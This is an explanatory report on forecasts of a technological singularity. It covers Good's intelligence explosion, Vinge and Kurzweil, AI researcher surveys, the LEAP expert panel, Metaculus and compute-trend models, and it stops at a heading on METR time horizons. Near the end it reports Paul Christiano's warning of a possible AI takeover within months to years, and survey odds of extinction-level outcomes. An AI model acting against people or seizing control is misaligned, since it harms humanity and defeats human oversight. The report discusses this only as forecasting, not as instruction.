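# Forecasts of a technological singularity and what they mean for policy today

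## What a technological singularity is and which milestones forecasters use

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which people can no longer predict or control technological change. In most accounts, artificial intelligence (AI) causes this by becoming better than people at designing AI, so that progress no longer depends on how fast people can think. The word comes from mathematics and physics. A function has a singularity where it is undefined, as when dividing by zero, and physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. Writers have applied it to human history for almost seventy years, with several different meanings.

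### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. In one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his late friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster pace of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before.

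The statistician I. J. Good brought machines smarter than people into the discussion. Good (1962) imagined teaching an intelligent machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) developed this idea into an argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the machine that starts it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it would show people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. He also guessed that it would use vast artificial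 neural circuitry, which is broadly how today's systems work.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to this prospect. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt in print. The essay that spread the idea was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. It predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. His main analogy came from evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can test ideas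 in their heads thousands of times faster. Vinge expected superhuman minds to open a similar gap over people, at which point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded".

The best-known forecast is from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in a 2005 book that the singularity would come around 2045 and kept that date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) retraces his calculation with page numbers. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, when the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion such purchases, so each year's new hardware would match all human brains. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected a thousand dollars to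 buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's new hardware to have a billion times the computing capacity of all human brains.

AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, could find no reason in Kurzweil's book why a billionfold surplus would transform the world when a mere match would not. Kurzweil also argued that software would keep up with hardware, but he never expressed that claim in years. His singularity is gentler than Vinge's. People merge with AI by connecting their brains to it, they adapt as they go, and growth stays finite.

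Good's deadline passed without such a machine, Vinge's window closes in 2030, and Kurzweil's date is still nineteen years away.

### Three claims that share a name

By 2007 the term "singularity" had become muddled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its main users, separated three ideas behind it in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

The accelerating-change claim, which he associated with Kurzweil, is that advances in technology speed up further advances. In its strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon claim is that once minds smarter than ours exist, the future becomes far stranger than we imagine. Its strong form is that we can foresee nothing about that future, because anyone who could predict what a superhuman mind would do would have to be as clever as that mind. Good's intelligence-explosion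 claim is that AI improves AI in a feedback loop, with each round making the next one faster.

The mild versions of these ideas fit together well, but the strong versions contradict each other, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's computing trends past the arrival of superhuman AI is making a prediction that the strong event-horizon claim rules out. They are also assuming that smarter designers would not change the trend, which contradicts the explosion claim. So evidence for one idea does not necessarily support the others. A chart of falling computer prices supports accelerating change but provides little evidence about whether AI can improve itself in a runaway process.

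Later writers tried to clarify the term. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) found that every careful account included acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, meaning AI (or enhanced humans) far beyond the best human minds. He also warned that people use the same word for two opposite prospects, a dangerous takeover by machines and a hopeful enhancement of humans. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable results), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a strict sense in which speed and intelligence become infinite. The argument for the strict sense is that if machines double their own speed in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on, they complete infinitely many doublings in four years. Physical limits rule out infinite speed but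 still allow a great deal of growth.

### Good's argument in steps

The explosion is the claim with the most structure, and so the easiest to examine. Chalmers rebuilt it as three premises and a conclusion, with deliberately generous time limits:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. Once that AI exists, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
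3. Once AI more intelligent than any human exists, superintelligence will follow within decades. Chalmers pictures a system as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.
4. Therefore superintelligence will come.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument therefore does not show that a singularity is inevitable, because it sets aside the possibility that people decide to prevent one. This makes it weaker than it first looks, and more relevant to government. Vinge was more fatalistic. He thought the competitive advantage of automation was so large that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else developed it first.

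Chalmers supports the opening premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to produce it faster. Whether human-level AI then leads to superhuman AI depends on how it is built. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after creating it, but copying a human brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent.

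The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis may be false. If a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence keeps increasing but the total gain stays below 22%, so there is no intelligence explosion. Intelligence may also have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems may be no better at design.

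Some critics object that "intelligence" is not a single measurable thing. Chalmers answers that the argument for a singularity works with any skill that helps produce more of itself, such as programming, as long as other abilities we care about grow along with it. This is one reason forecasters now watch coding and AI research so closely.

### The milestones that stand in for it

Almost no forecaster except Kurzweil puts a date on "the singularity" itself, since there is no agreed way to tell whether it has happened. Forecasters instead predict when milestones will be reached, and most of the terms they use come from three sources.

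*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) models how AI might come to automate its own development. The table lists the milestones roughly from easiest to hardest.

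| Milestone | When it counts as reached |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches skilled people across most cognitive work; the exact threshold differs by source |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would prefer the AI to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
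| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people |
| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The order is only approximate. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive before AGI, because AI research is one field and AGI covers most fields. HLMI includes physical work and superintelligence does not, so a system in a data centre might outthink everyone alive before any robot could wire a new house. HLMI and full automation of labour seem almost equivalent, since occupations consist of tasks and Grace and colleagues told respondents in both cases to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. Yet the pooled answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by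 2047 and of full automation by 2116, and the researchers do not know why the dates are so far apart.

AGI is the hardest of these milestones to define. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition. Other forecasters set a much higher bar, requiring AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work the RAND review describes, compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition and express the result as a percentage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weak spots.

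Even HLMI has two meanings. In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant machines that do most jobs as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than the newer survey's standard of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The RAND review, whose text was largely drafted by language models under human direction, at one point attaches the older definition to the newer survey's dates. A reader who misses this error will mistake a forecast about a very hard milestone for one about a much easier one. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises on AGI, participants' recommendations also varied sharply with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had left.

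### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters who share a definition can still be predicting dates for different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. The first is capability, when a system can first do something, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when widely used products or working methods include that capability. The third is social transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

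In their example, an AI researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. If a laboratory does build AGI in 2030, it may hold the system back for legal or strategic reasons. Customers then have to buy it, trust it and reorganise their work around it before employment figures change. If this takes fifteen years, both forecasts are correct.

Accepting both dates, however, means accepting a fifteen-year lag, which people disagree about. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, though using a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory.

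The stage that matters depends on the decision. An AI that can help attack a power grid is a security problem as soon as it exists, however few people have access to it, but a retraining programme can wait for signs in the labour market.

### How to read a forecast date

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive, and it is most useful when it gives a probability for each date. The survey's pooled forecast for HLMI gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The second date is the median, so on this forecast HLMI is as likely to arrive after 2047 as before it. "Researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" is a poor summary because it omits the 10% chance of arrival by 2027, and a government may have more reason to plan for that early arrival than for the median.

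These distributions are usually skewed, with a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project explained in an exchange with readers that disappointing progress may therefore make forecasters less certain about the date. Growth in computing power and research staff slows in later years, so the remaining probability spreads over more years.

To make the curve, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve to each set and averaged the curves. The average therefore reflects both each person's uncertainty and disagreement between people. The type of curve they chose always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a chance that the milestone is never reached. For the HLMI question, they also asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

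A wide probability distribution gives planners odds to use, but under deep uncertainty experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Forecasters have no past singularities from which to estimate the odds, as insurers do with house fires. Clearer definitions would settle only part of the dispute. Sarma and colleagues note that peers with similar training and the same data often reach very different views of both timing and risk. Averaging their forecasts hides their disagreement about how the world works.

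### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, though engineers still steer much of the work. AI has not reached HLMI, if only because HLMI includes every physical job.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that the singularity had already begun, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund the same in October. Both companies sell AI, which is a reason for some caution. Altman also described the transition as one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This is the accelerating-change claim, and someone could accept it without expecting an intelligence explosion.

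## What AI researchers and forecasters say when asked

Altman and Clark were giving their own opinions. Researchers have surveyed AI experts since at least 2009 to learn what the wider field expects. Most readers see the results reduced to a single year, which depends on whom the organisers invite, how they word the question and how they combine answers that can differ by centuries.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

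In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) set out to measure the split between people who worried about superintelligence within decades and those who dismissed it as science fiction. Their survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, used the easier definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers most jobs. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

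Grace and colleagues use the harder version, which covers every task. They have asked almost the same questions since 2016, so readers can compare answers over time. The table shows the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50% probability.

| Survey | HLMI (all tasks) | Full automation of labour (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
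| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The organisers had also widened their invitations from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the wider pool does not explain the shift.

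The 2023 round is still the most widely cited. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon", but Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest in early 2026. The best-known expert estimate of when human-level AI will arrive is therefore three years old, and it predates the AI agents that now write most of the code at leading companies.

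### How three answers become a curve

Each survey respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, in one of two formats. Half were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half were given three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and supplied the probabilities. Someone with a settled view would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

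In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and the answers do not show which wording better captures what researchers believe. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found the same effect in the same direction. The wording effect cannot explain the recent shift, however, because even the longer wait in 2023 was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from the 2022 survey.

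Three points from each respondent do not determine a whole curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers for AI Impacts. The original analysis had used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, which can pass exactly through two of a person's points but usually misses the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points, the pooled forecast barely changed.

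The method of averaging makes more difference. Grace and colleagues averaged all respondents' probabilities for each calendar year. Averaging the years themselves would not be useful, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. Among those who gave years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70.

An average of probabilities can mislead, even though no single answer can exceed 100%. Adamczewski found that researchers' estimates for full automation by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. If half of a group says 2% and the other half says 98%, the average is 50%, although nobody gave an answer close to that.

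The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts adds to the confusion. It shows how precisely the survey measures the average, and it shrinks as the sample grows, whether or not researchers agree. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

### Why tasks and occupations draw different dates

Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap between the two dates, but they point out that the questions differ in more than one word. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. The people who got the occupation question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs together.

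*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, even if machines were better at everything. If so, they overlooked the question's instruction to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. The review also suggests that they did not think very carefully.

According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The raw answers in Adamczewski show a median of 10% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by the same year. These pooled numbers are inconsistent, because HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does and so cannot be more likely than AI that can do that one job. Different people answered the two questions, so each respondent may still have been consistent.

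Another part of the survey gives some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. If progress continues at that rate, the median area will reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 years forecast for full automation. This is weak evidence, though, because machines won't be able to do everything until the slowest area reaches human level, and that could take much longer.

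Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of the same question and weights them equally. For each year, he takes the median probability instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original method doesn't reach 80% until 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations.

The date moved from 2047 to 2073 entirely because of choices about how to analyze the same survey answers. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, but very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is much more confident that the headline result should show the range of opinion. A quarter of researchers gave the merged milestone less than a 1% chance of being reached by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

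He also checked how other writers use the survey. Of seven recent papers that reported either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. Policymakers who know the survey second-hand have probably seen the date for tasks, which is the earlier of the two.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion. It holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop like Good's could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave an even chance (41–60%) that the argument is broadly correct.

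Researchers also answered two questions about the world two years and thirty years after HLMI. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster after two years and an 80% chance after thirty. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the figures were 10% and 60%. Since 2016, researchers have moved their forecasts of HLMI more than a decade earlier, but these answers have hardly changed. Only the last figure is different, up from 50%. The typical respondent doubts that a sudden explosion will follow HLMI but takes the possibility seriously, and expects something similar to happen over a generation.

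The last two questions count time from HLMI, whose definition includes physical work. A feedback loop in software needs only AI that can do AI research, so a person could accept all these answers and still expect an intelligence explosion to begin before HLMI.

Researchers were also divided over whether the results of HLMI would be good. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

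### A panel that answers every month

Occasional surveys are too slow for a field that changes from month to month, and their respondents rarely learn how accurate they were. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to deal with both problems. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, with a new set of questions every month. For most of the questions, the institute can later check the forecasts against what happened.

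At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Panellists spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The institute puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and to 60 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. It is unclear whether that skill extends to forecasts about AI in 2050.

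The experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. In the first three rounds, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the expert groups on every question that indicated faster or slower progress. It found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance would produce about 5%. Economists on this panel are no more sceptical than people who work at AI companies. Most of the disagreement is within each profession. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

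The November and December 2025 round was about AI research itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that the institute wanted forecasts about the mechanism behind an explosion of AI capabilities. The questions covered hard programming problems, hiring, data centres and the value of AI companies per employee. If AI took over research, a company might become far more valuable without hiring more people.

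The median expert expected the top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, and entry-level workers to remain about 7% of new hires at large technology firms. Neither forecast suggests a runaway process, but a laboratory could automate much of its research before either number changed, so the forecasts are only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion. The median expert also expected the best score on one hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

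### Turning the panel's answer into a date

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in its eighth round of questions, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

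Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80%. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

It would be a mistake to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050". The dates apply only to futures in which the panel does agree before 2100, and the median expert gives a 20% chance that it never does. Every probability on the conditional curve therefore has to shrink by a factor of 0.8:

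- By 2039, the chance is 0.8 × 25% = 20%.
- By 2050, it is 0.8 × 50% = 40%.
- By 2065, it is 0.8 × 75% = 60%.

The unconditional 50% date is the year when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, which is 50% divided by 0.8. The curve is at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in roughly 2057, seven years after the headline figure. The calculation is approximate because it treats the median answers to separate questions as if one person had given them all.

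This date is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, even though the panel's definition of AGI is in some ways easier to meet because it excludes physical work. Part of the difference may be that panellists were forecasting when most of a panel would recognise an affordable product as AGI, and a laboratory could have a working system years before that.

Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. They were also more optimistic about programming. They expected that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. In the first three rounds, superforecasters had usually predicted less progress than experts when the two disagreed.

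### How much the panel expects AI to matter by 2040

The same round repeated a question from summer 2025 about the size of AI's effect on society. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

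On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Superforecasters gave nearly the same numbers. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25.

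These revisions are modest for nine months of rapid progress. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" over the same period.

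As a group, the experts give a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance that the panel will have recognised AGI by 2039. The comparison mixes an average with a median, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, the gap suggests that many panellists think AI could transform society without ever meeting their definition of AGI, so a government that waits for an agreed AGI date might act too late.

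The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, compared with 15% for a catastrophe from any cause.

### A share of votes that became a probability

The panel's most quotable early result was wrong as first published. In the first round, experts considered three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, and repeated the figure in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

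The institute had instead asked the panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows why that percentage differs from the probability of the scenario. A forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it does not. The answer with the best expected score is then the average of 49 and 13, weighted by those chances, which is more than a third of the panel and well above 23%.

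The published figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many panellists noticed the difference. The question was three and a half pages long, and most of it described the scenarios. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it, and a footnote in the report described yet another version.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The staff defended the question's design. They said experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count their votes, so the question lets them score forecasters. They also said the report's main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18. titotal accepted both points but wanted a direct question about probability as well, which seems the right fix. The uncorrected sentence remains in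 a copy of the institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, which many forecasters do not expect. Making the slowest option this ambitious may pull answers towards faster progress.

The AGI question is also about a panel's vote, but it avoids the worst of this problem because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree. Their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about how the panel will judge it.

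### The Metaculus forecast

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and revise them as news arrives. Its best-known question on AGI has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. According to 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, but still much sooner than in 2020, when the median forecast was 50 years away.

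The question resolves only after a single AI system passes four tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on both a broad set of exam questions and a set of programming problems.

80,000 Hours criticises this definition as both too strict and too lenient. A system that could do any office job would fail if it could not build the car. Another system might pass all four tests and still be unable to manage a long project or have a new scientific idea, abilities that an intelligence explosion would need. The date of 2033 is 24 years earlier than the one derived from the expert panel, but much of the gap may exist because the two forecasts describe different events.

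### Named forecasters and company leaders

Individual forecasters can explain their reasoning and can revise a date within a day, faster than any survey. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks about fifteen forecasts, mostly from named people who have published more than one date for roughly the same milestone, AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, then moved theirs later during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a date moved it earlier.

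The company's own forecaster was among them and found the pattern uncomfortable. Someone who can guess which way they will next revise a forecast should revise it now, because a good forecast already accounts for what its author expects to learn.

Another wave of revisions came in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported that AI development was speeding up inside Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project, which uses a model to make its forecasts, moved its dates sharply earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless governments or companies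 slow development. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave the starkest warning. Forbes Australia reported that in Toronto that month he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Mowshowitz, Christiano told Patel that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause in development. None of the surveys gives a date for a takeover. A takeover requires AI that is capable enough, acts against people and succeeds, so a person could share Christiano's dates for AI progress and still think a takeover unlikely. Listeners may also interpret "high risk" differently, with one taking it to mean 10% and another 60%.

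Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the new dates for Defense One, a military news site. The headline was that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which is best read as the early end of a range. Mowshowitz could agree with that headline while putting the odds below 50%.

For years, leaders of AI companies have given early dates for AGI. In January 2025 Altman thought it would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said five to ten years, possibly nearer five. Anthropic went further and made an official forecast to the US government in March 2025. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis from the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes the company as expecting "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun.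 By "powerful AI" it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

### What selection and incentives do to the answers

Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited to the survey of AI researchers replied, and those who care most about superintelligence may have been the most likely to do so. To limit this bias, AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress and paid many respondents $50. Of those who answered a first question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also compared respondents with people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so a representative sample would probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

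AI Impacts is defending its own survey here, but the evidence is fairly good. The respondents' lack of forecasting skill is a bigger problem than the response rate. A researcher can publish excellent work on one kind of algorithm without ever having thought about when machines will do every job. The forecast date is twice as far away when respondents are asked for probabilities instead of years, so many of them are presumably making up an answer on the spot. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on this question undefined.

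The Forecasting Research Institute picked its panellists for their standing in their fields, and they have time to think. Scoring gives them a reason to be accurate about next year but little reason to be accurate about 2050, because those forecasts won't be scored for decades.

Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, so those who forecast AGI tend to be unusually interested in AI. 80,000 Hours describes two groups of skilled forecasters who used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. In 2022, 33 superforecasters with no special knowledge of AI gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which explains some of the difference. The rest could be because studying AI makes people better informed about it, or because people who already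 expect dramatic change choose to study it, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

Company leaders have both the best information and the strongest motive to exaggerate. They see systems months before the public does, and early dates help them attract investors and staff. Still, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the 18 months to October 2026 their forecasts were closer than those of researchers or superforecasters. Their motive to exaggerate is a good reason to push their dates back somewhat, but not to replace them with the date from a 2023 survey.

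Independent commentators have less money at stake, but they read the same reports and each other's work. Much of the change in forecasts in November followed one assessment of one company. Mowshowitz thought that many of those revising their dates were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If ten people shorten their timelines after reading the same document, a government has learned mainly that the document is persuasive, and it should examine the evidence in the document before treating the ten forecasts as independent.

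## Forecasts built from trends in computing and task length

Forecasters who extend a trend have to show how they arrived at a year, which survey respondents rarely do. They need a measured quantity, its growth rate, and a threshold that represents the milestone, and they calculate the date from these. Most of the disagreement is about the threshold, which nobody can measure in advance.

### Kurzweil's computers and Cotra's brains

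Kurzweil's forecast extends a trend in computing, and its date depends mostly on the growth rate. He expected the computation that a thousand dollars buys to rise a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That takes about thirty doublings in roughly thirteen years, or one every five months. Kurzweil defended such speeds by arguing that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If it stayed at two years, the same thirty doublings would take sixty years, and his singularity would move from 2045 to the 2090s.

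In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a more careful version. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and then when somebody could afford it. She based the amount of computation on six comparisons with biology. The smallest, about 10²⁴ operations, was the computation one brain performs while growing up, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds. The largest, about 10⁴¹ operations, was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She assumed that hardware prices and the computation needed for a given result would each halve roughly every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached a limit. Her weighted average of the six comparisons gave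 a median date of around 2050.

At those rates, the affordable amount of computation grows tenfold about every two and a half years. The smallest and largest comparisons differ by seventeen factors of ten, so switching between them moves the date by more than forty years. Better data on chip prices would not have helped her choose which comparison to use. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold to an AI able to automate AI research. Central estimates from models of this kind now fall in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues.

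### How METR measures a time horizon

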